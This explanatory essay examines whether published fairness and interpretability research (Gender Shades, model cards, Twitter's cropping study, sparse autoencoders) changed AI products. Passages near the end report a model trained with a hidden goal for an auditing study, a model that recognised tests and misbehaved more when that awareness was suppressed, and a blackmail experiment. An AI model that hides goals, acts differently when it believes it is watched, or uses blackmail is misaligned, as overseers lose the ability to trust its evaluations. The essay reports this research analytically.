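An empty cell may mean that the company skipped the test, kept the result private, or used its own test instead. Anthropic's blackmail experiment, for example, wasn't a standard benchmark but revealed a serious fault. However, buyers can't use private tests to compare two products.

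General openness about models has declined as well. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Particle.news' *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index Finds Adoption Surging*. Stanford HAI notes that transparency had improved the year before. Its earlier article *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) also reported that the industry was withholding key information. A score like this can fall either because companies disclose less or because the index adds harder questions or less open companies, so the 18-point drop isn't a direct measure of new secrecy. The score also doesn't measure how much fairness research a company publishes.

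Stanford HAI says that the standardised data needed to track progress in fairness and explainability doesn't exist. Researchers can count papers about biased models, but they can't tell from those counts whether the models are becoming less biased.

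## Whether publication changes how AI systems are built

Publishing fairness research, even hundreds of papers, doesn't guarantee that a company will change its products. Companies can also repair products without publishing anything, so an improvement that follows a paper is weak evidence that publication caused it. To credit publication, we need some reason to think the improvement would have come later, or not at all, if the findings had stayed private.

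The best evidence comes from face recognition. Researchers named three companies whose products had done badly on a test, and later compared them with two companies they hadn't named. For model cards, Twitter's cropping tool and sparse autoencoders (a method for making a model's internal activity readable), we can see what people did with the research, but we don't have as good a comparison.

### Face recognition before and after *Gender Shades*

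Companies could easily overlook their software's mistakes on dark-skinned women because the usual test images showed few of them. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that 79.6% of the people in one standard image collection and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. They assembled a more balanced set of 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They used these portraits to test gender-guessing products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii.

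Microsoft's product misjudged 20.8% of the dark-skinned women, according to WGBH News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology* (2018), and the other two products misjudged about a third. Gebru worked at Microsoft but didn't need inside access, because the companies sold the software to any developer.

The researchers sent their results to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on 19 December 2017, without telling any of them who the others were. In February 2018 they published all three names. IBM released a new version 66 days after the results were sent, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

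That August, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the new versions for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested systems from Amazon and the small face-recognition company Kairos, neither of which *Gender Shades* had covered.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Error for dark-skinned women, May 2017 | Same group, August 2018 | Error for all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
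| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Raji and Buolamwini report that error rates for dark-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points (written as "%" in their paper). In relative terms, IBM halved its error rate for this group, Face++ cut it by 88% and Microsoft by 93%. Overall error rates did not rise at any of the three companies.

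### What the comparison with Amazon and Kairos shows

Amazon's result makes it less likely that the three named companies improved only because all face recognition was improving in 2018. Amazon hadn't been named, and its software classified every light-skinned man correctly, but its error rate for dark-skinned women was close to what IBM's and Face++'s had been 15 months earlier. The researchers tested all five products on the same day, and they hadn't given the portraits to any company, so none could simply train on the files.

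However, nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in May 2017. If Amazon's error rate for dark-skinned women was 45% then, it fell by about 14 points without the company being named in the study, and the named companies improved by only 4 to 17 points more. If Amazon's rate was already 31%, the study might account for the named companies' whole improvement of 18 to 30 points.

The researchers also didn't randomly pick the companies that *Gender Shades* hadn't named. They added Amazon because it was promoting its software to police forces, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. Kairos may have improved its product because of that study, in which case the comparison understates the study's effect.

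The effect of publication is also hard to separate from the effect of the private warning. IBM's new version came out two weeks after the New York Times covered the study and one day before the researchers presented it at a conference, so IBM's engineers had probably started work before the public knew about the study. But IBM also knew that publication was coming, and a private complaint is much easier to ignore when the person making it will never publish.

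IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. Microsoft's announcement in June 2018 led to headlines such as "Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology" (Corbett and Vanian, 2018). Together with the comparison, these statements make a good case that the study at least made the improvements happen sooner, although a company might credit a famous study for work it had already planned.

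Better results on this test don't mean the products became fair. IBM used the information in the paper to rebuild the set of portraits, then reported an error rate of 3.46% for dark-skinned women. That was about a fifth of the rate the outside researchers measured, because IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. IBM also collected a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photos whose owners had not agreed to that use.

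Guessing gender is also only one of the tasks that face-analysis software performs. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied 189 face-recognition programs and found that many wrongly matched two different people far more often when they were Asian or African American than when they were white, with some programs doing so 10 to 100 times as often.

In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to American police, at least temporarily. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) traces IBM's decision partly to *Gender Shades* and partly to that summer's protests against racism. The protests explain the timing better, since all three companies acted within days of each other, more than two years after the study.

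Later papers often describe the study's effect with more confidence than the evidence allows. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of bias in image generators, is fairly careful and cites the follow-up to show that publishing results for each group can prompt changes. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) credits outside scrutiny with fairer AI systems but doesn't discuss the missing measurements for Amazon and Kairos.

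*Gender Shades* is also an unusual example for a debate about corporate labs. It was mainly an academic project that studied finished products and named them. Most fairness papers from companies describe a method without naming a product, so we can't assume they create the same pressure.

### Model cards

The model card, which includes separate results for each group, is the best-known practice to come out of a Google fairness paper. Mitchell, Gebru, Raji and several colleagues proposed it in 2019, and Google now claims that it and the wider industry have adopted model cards.

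The claim is true of the model card format. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, looked at all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 and found cards for 32,111 of them, or about 43%. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. However, the researchers counted any text file in the place where Hugging Face expects a card, and the average card had only 191 words.

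They then searched the cards for the sections that a complete one should have.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| How the developers trained the model | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had built the model but not how well it worked. Liang and colleagues found results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all model cards. Those results tended to be a single score for everyone, which is the kind of reporting the 2019 proposal was meant to replace. The researchers found sections by searching for keywords, so they will have missed some with unusual wording, but probably not enough to change the overall finding.

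Of the 639 model cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 contained standard text from software that builds models automatically and also writes part of the card. Most other sections, including limitations and evaluation, were appearing in a falling share of cards. A tool that measured errors by group and added them to the card might therefore achieve more than another paper asking developers to do so.

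Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is rare in this field. One of them, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone:

effect = (change in models with new cards) − (change in the other models)

The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart. In the first batch of 26 models, weekly downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group. In the second batch of 16, they rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but by their own dates the holiday fell within the periods for both batches. With so few models, the 29% rise could also be partly luck.

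The experiment measured only how many people downloaded a model. A model card might do the most good by persuading someone not to use a model for medical advice, but by this measure that would count as a failure. Nobody seems to have tested whether having to write a card leads developers to find and fix unfair errors, which is the effect that matters most here.

The leading companies still issue cards for their new models, but they decide when to publish them and what to include. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a card about three weeks later. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't one of its most advanced models. The missing fairness scores in Stanford's 2026 AI Index fit the same pattern, since companies still publish cards but often leave the part about groups empty.

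### Twitter's cropping tool

Twitter used to crop large photos automatically. A model predicted which point in a photo would draw people's eyes, and Twitter cut the preview around that point. In September 2020 users noticed that when a picture contained a black person and a white person, the preview often showed only the white one.

In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra, all at Twitter, tested the company's image-cropping tool for bias. They repeatedly placed portraits of two people side by side and recorded which face the tool selected. An unbiased tool would select each group half the time. Twitter's tool selected women over men 8 percentage points more often than that, and white people over black people 4 points more often. The bias towards white people was 7 points among women and 2 among men.

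These effects are smaller than many people remember. *Can AI be Auditable?* describes the tool as significantly more likely to highlight white faces, which might suggest that it nearly always did. A 4-point departure from parity means that the tool chose the white person in about 54 of every 100 pairings.

Yee and her colleagues also explained how a tool like this can turn a slight preference into a large one. The tool always picks the highest-scoring point, so if one face scores 0.51 and the other 0.49, the preview shows only the first. If one group had that slight advantage in every picture, the tool would choose that group every time. Improving the model would shrink the differences in score, but the tool would still have to leave somebody out. The researchers therefore argued for letting users decide how to crop their own pictures.

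Twitter did stop cropping most photos automatically, but the change began before it published the study that is often credited with it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Twitter responded at once to users' complaints and said it was "prioritizing work" on the problem. In October 2020, Twitter said it wanted to rely less on automatic cropping. It began testing full-size previews in March 2021 and gave them to everyone on its phone apps in early May, about two weeks before it published the study.

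Publishing the study can't have caused the main change. The internal research may have helped, since Twitter's managers could have known the results before they decided. The clearest effect came from users' complaints, which were possible only because anyone could upload a picture of two faces and look at the preview. If the bias had been in a system that screens job applicants, rejected applicants couldn't have seen how it treated the others.

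Publication let outsiders continue the work. Twitter released its code, and in August 2021 Rumman Chowdhury's ethics team offered prizes to people who found other biases in the model. The winner showed that the model also preferred faces that looked younger and slimmer. The cropping tool stayed off most previews, but about 15 months after the contest Twitter laid off most of Chowdhury's team, who might have tested the next tool.

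### Sparse autoencoders

Publishing interpretability research has clearly changed what other researchers do. For example, the tests of saliency maps in 2018 led people to check their explanation methods more carefully. It is harder to find a product that a company built differently because of a published interpretability paper.

Sparse autoencoders are a good test because several companies worked on them in public. While a language model processes a word, its state at any stage is a long list of numbers. A single number usually means nothing on its own, because the model uses the same number for many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the list, *x*, as a much longer list of "features", *f*, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

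f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

W, V, b and c are numbers that the second network learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Researchers train it to make this sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the error in the rebuilt list. The second is a penalty for using many features at once, and λ sets how heavy it is. The network therefore learns to describe each moment with a few features out of thousands, and people can often tell what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

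Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) identified features in a tiny model that represented things like DNA sequences and legal language. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's products. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers turned it up, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. Others seemed to represent deception, flattery and gender bias.

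Publication led directly to Gemma Scope, a free release of more than 400 trained sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's researchers built it using a method from a rival company's papers, and academics who couldn't afford to train hundreds of autoencoders could then use them.

DeepMind then published evidence against its own tool. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), its interpretability team tested whether the features could help detect when a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. Requests were hard to detect when they were disguised in ways that didn't appear in the detector's training data. The team compared detectors built from the features against a linear probe, a much simpler method that multiplies each number in the original list by a weight and adds up the results.

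The linear probe did better than the detector built from sparse autoencoders, especially on unfamiliar disguises. A detector built from a few of the autoencoders' concepts should have worked well on new disguises if those were the concepts the model actually uses. The team concluded that it should give sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and published that conclusion.

A negative result like this is among the most useful things a corporate lab can publish. It can save rivals months of work, which gives the lab a commercial reason to keep it secret, and it is unflattering to the company that had promoted the tool. DeepMind published it within weeks of the Financial Times' report on its stricter publication rules, so those rules evidently didn't stop every negative result.

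The team's findings didn't end work on autoencoders, and shouldn't have, because the team had tested only some uses. An autoencoder may be poor at detecting a danger that people can already describe, but still help them notice something they hadn't thought to look for. In December 2025, DeepMind released a second Gemma Scope for its newer Gemma 3 models.

### Interpretability in testing before release

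Anthropic has used these methods in deciding whether its models are safe to release. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), its researchers trained a model to have a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and some of their members used sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so the exercise doesn't show that they needed interpretability.

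Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) that the model often recognised that it was being tested, and sometimes said so. This makes good behaviour in a test hard to interpret, because the model might behave worse when it thinks the situation is real. Anthropic's researchers found internal representations connected with this suspicion, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. In some cases the model then misbehaved somewhat more often, but not enough for Anthropic to consider it unsafe to release.

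Testers who could only read the model's answers couldn't have run this experiment. If the model had behaved very badly once it stopped suspecting a test, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to delay the release. The method left the company better informed, but Anthropic released the model and doesn't claim in the card that interpretability changed that decision.

Anthropic used interpretability to study a training fault in Claude Opus 4.6, according to the model's system card (February 2026). During training, the model sometimes worked out the right answer to a maths problem but kept writing a different one, apparently because the answer key was wrong. The researchers found that features associated with panic and frustration were active while this happened. This may help engineers understand the fault, but it isn't an example of a company holding back a model because of an interpretability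 finding.

Google had made a broader claim in 2023, when Croak wrote that its staff had widely used its Learning Interpretability Tool to debug models, find fairness problems and "review model releases". She gave no example of a release that the tool stopped or changed. There may have been some, since a company has little reason to announce a product it never launched. But without examples, readers can't tell whether the tool changed decisions or whether staff used it and then approved releases they would have approved anyway.

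### Google's claims about its own papers

Google makes similar claims about its responsible AI papers, but readers can check some much more fully than others. In a 2024 report, Google wrote that a 2023 paper listing the kinds of harm that algorithms can cause had "informed our pre-launch risk assessments", and it referred readers to a later page for more. That page describes how Google adapts its risk assessments to different products, but doesn't mention the paper or any product that Google changed because of it.

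Another 2023 paper, from DeepMind, proposed an early-warning system for dangerous abilities in AI models. Google says it uses the system to inform decisions about training, deployment and security. How much effect this has had depends on whether it has ever led Google to stop a training run or has only changed the company's paperwork.

Google's claim about Gboard, its phone keyboard, is more specific. In February 2024 Google trained language models for Gboard in more than seven languages, using a method from a 2023 paper to limit how much the models can reveal about any one user. But that research is about privacy, and Google hasn't given an equally clear account for fairness research, where its main example is the 30% cut in shocking search results.

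Even if all these claims are true, they show only that Google uses its research, not that it needed to publish it. The Gboard engineers could have learned the method from a colleague or an internal memo. Publication may still have helped indirectly, because outside experts can find mistakes in a privacy method before a company relies on it, but Google doesn't say this happened. Of Google's examples, the model card most clearly needed to be published, since Hugging Face's users couldn't have adopted a form that only Google's staff had seen.

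Companies could make it much easier to check claims that published research changed their products. Google could say which product decision a paper changed, what it had planned before, and how the system's errors changed afterwards. Without these details, outsiders have to look for indirect signs, such as patent citations. Ahmed and colleagues found that patents rarely cite responsible AI research.

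### Press attention, regulation and other explanations

Many people would say that newspapers changed these systems much more than research papers did. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms and found that the algorithms' owners responded sooner to criticism that was widely seen. Officials in Oregon had spent four years using a program that predicted which children were at risk of abuse. They decided to drop it two weeks after an Associated Press story. Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin, and the company didn't respond to users who complained until one of their posts went viral.

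*Gender Shades* also had the advantage of publicity. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told Congress that media in more than 40 countries had covered her research. She also said she had met "corporate hostility" for publishing it, so the attention didn't make every company cooperative.

But press attention is sometimes a result of publication. If a company fixes its product because of a newspaper story based on a study, publishing the study still caused the fix. Press attention is a separate explanation only where reporters or users found the problem themselves, as with Twitter's cropping. This suggests that a paper will put little pressure on its subject if nobody outside the field reads it, and few people outside the field read most of the thousand papers Google publishes in a year.

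Regulation also affects what AI developers document. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to publish a report with each new one. If documentation improves after 2026, much of the improvement will be due to these laws. But research can also influence laws. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited *Gender Shades* in letters to federal agencies about police use of face recognition, and Johnson and colleagues found that many organisations cited the paper when they suspended the use or sale of the technology.

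Legal action in their cases usually took several years. Owners gave up most of the 24 abandoned systems voluntarily, and few explained why. The researchers relied on public sources and suspect that shareholders or financial forecasts influenced some decisions that companies attributed to ethics. They also chose cases with plenty of public documentation, which makes unnoticed campaigns the least likely to be in the sample, so 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate for criticism in general.

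Some changes would have come without publication, because face-recognition software that makes fewer mistakes on dark-skinned women is a better product to sell. Microsoft's engineers might have collected more varied photos by 2019 unprompted. In that case, publication brought the improvement forward by a year or so. That still benefited anyone the software would have misjudged during that year, but it is a smaller effect than many accounts claim.

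For a better test, an auditor who found the same fault in 20 products could tell all 20 companies privately, then publish the names of 10 chosen at random and wait six months before naming the rest. If the first 10 improved more, we would know that publication had an effect beyond that of the private warning. The delay would leave some users unaware that their product was faulty, so it would be defensible only for faults that do little damage. For products used to decide who gets a loan or a job, the auditor should publish all 20 names at once and accept weaker evidence about whether publication caused any improvement.
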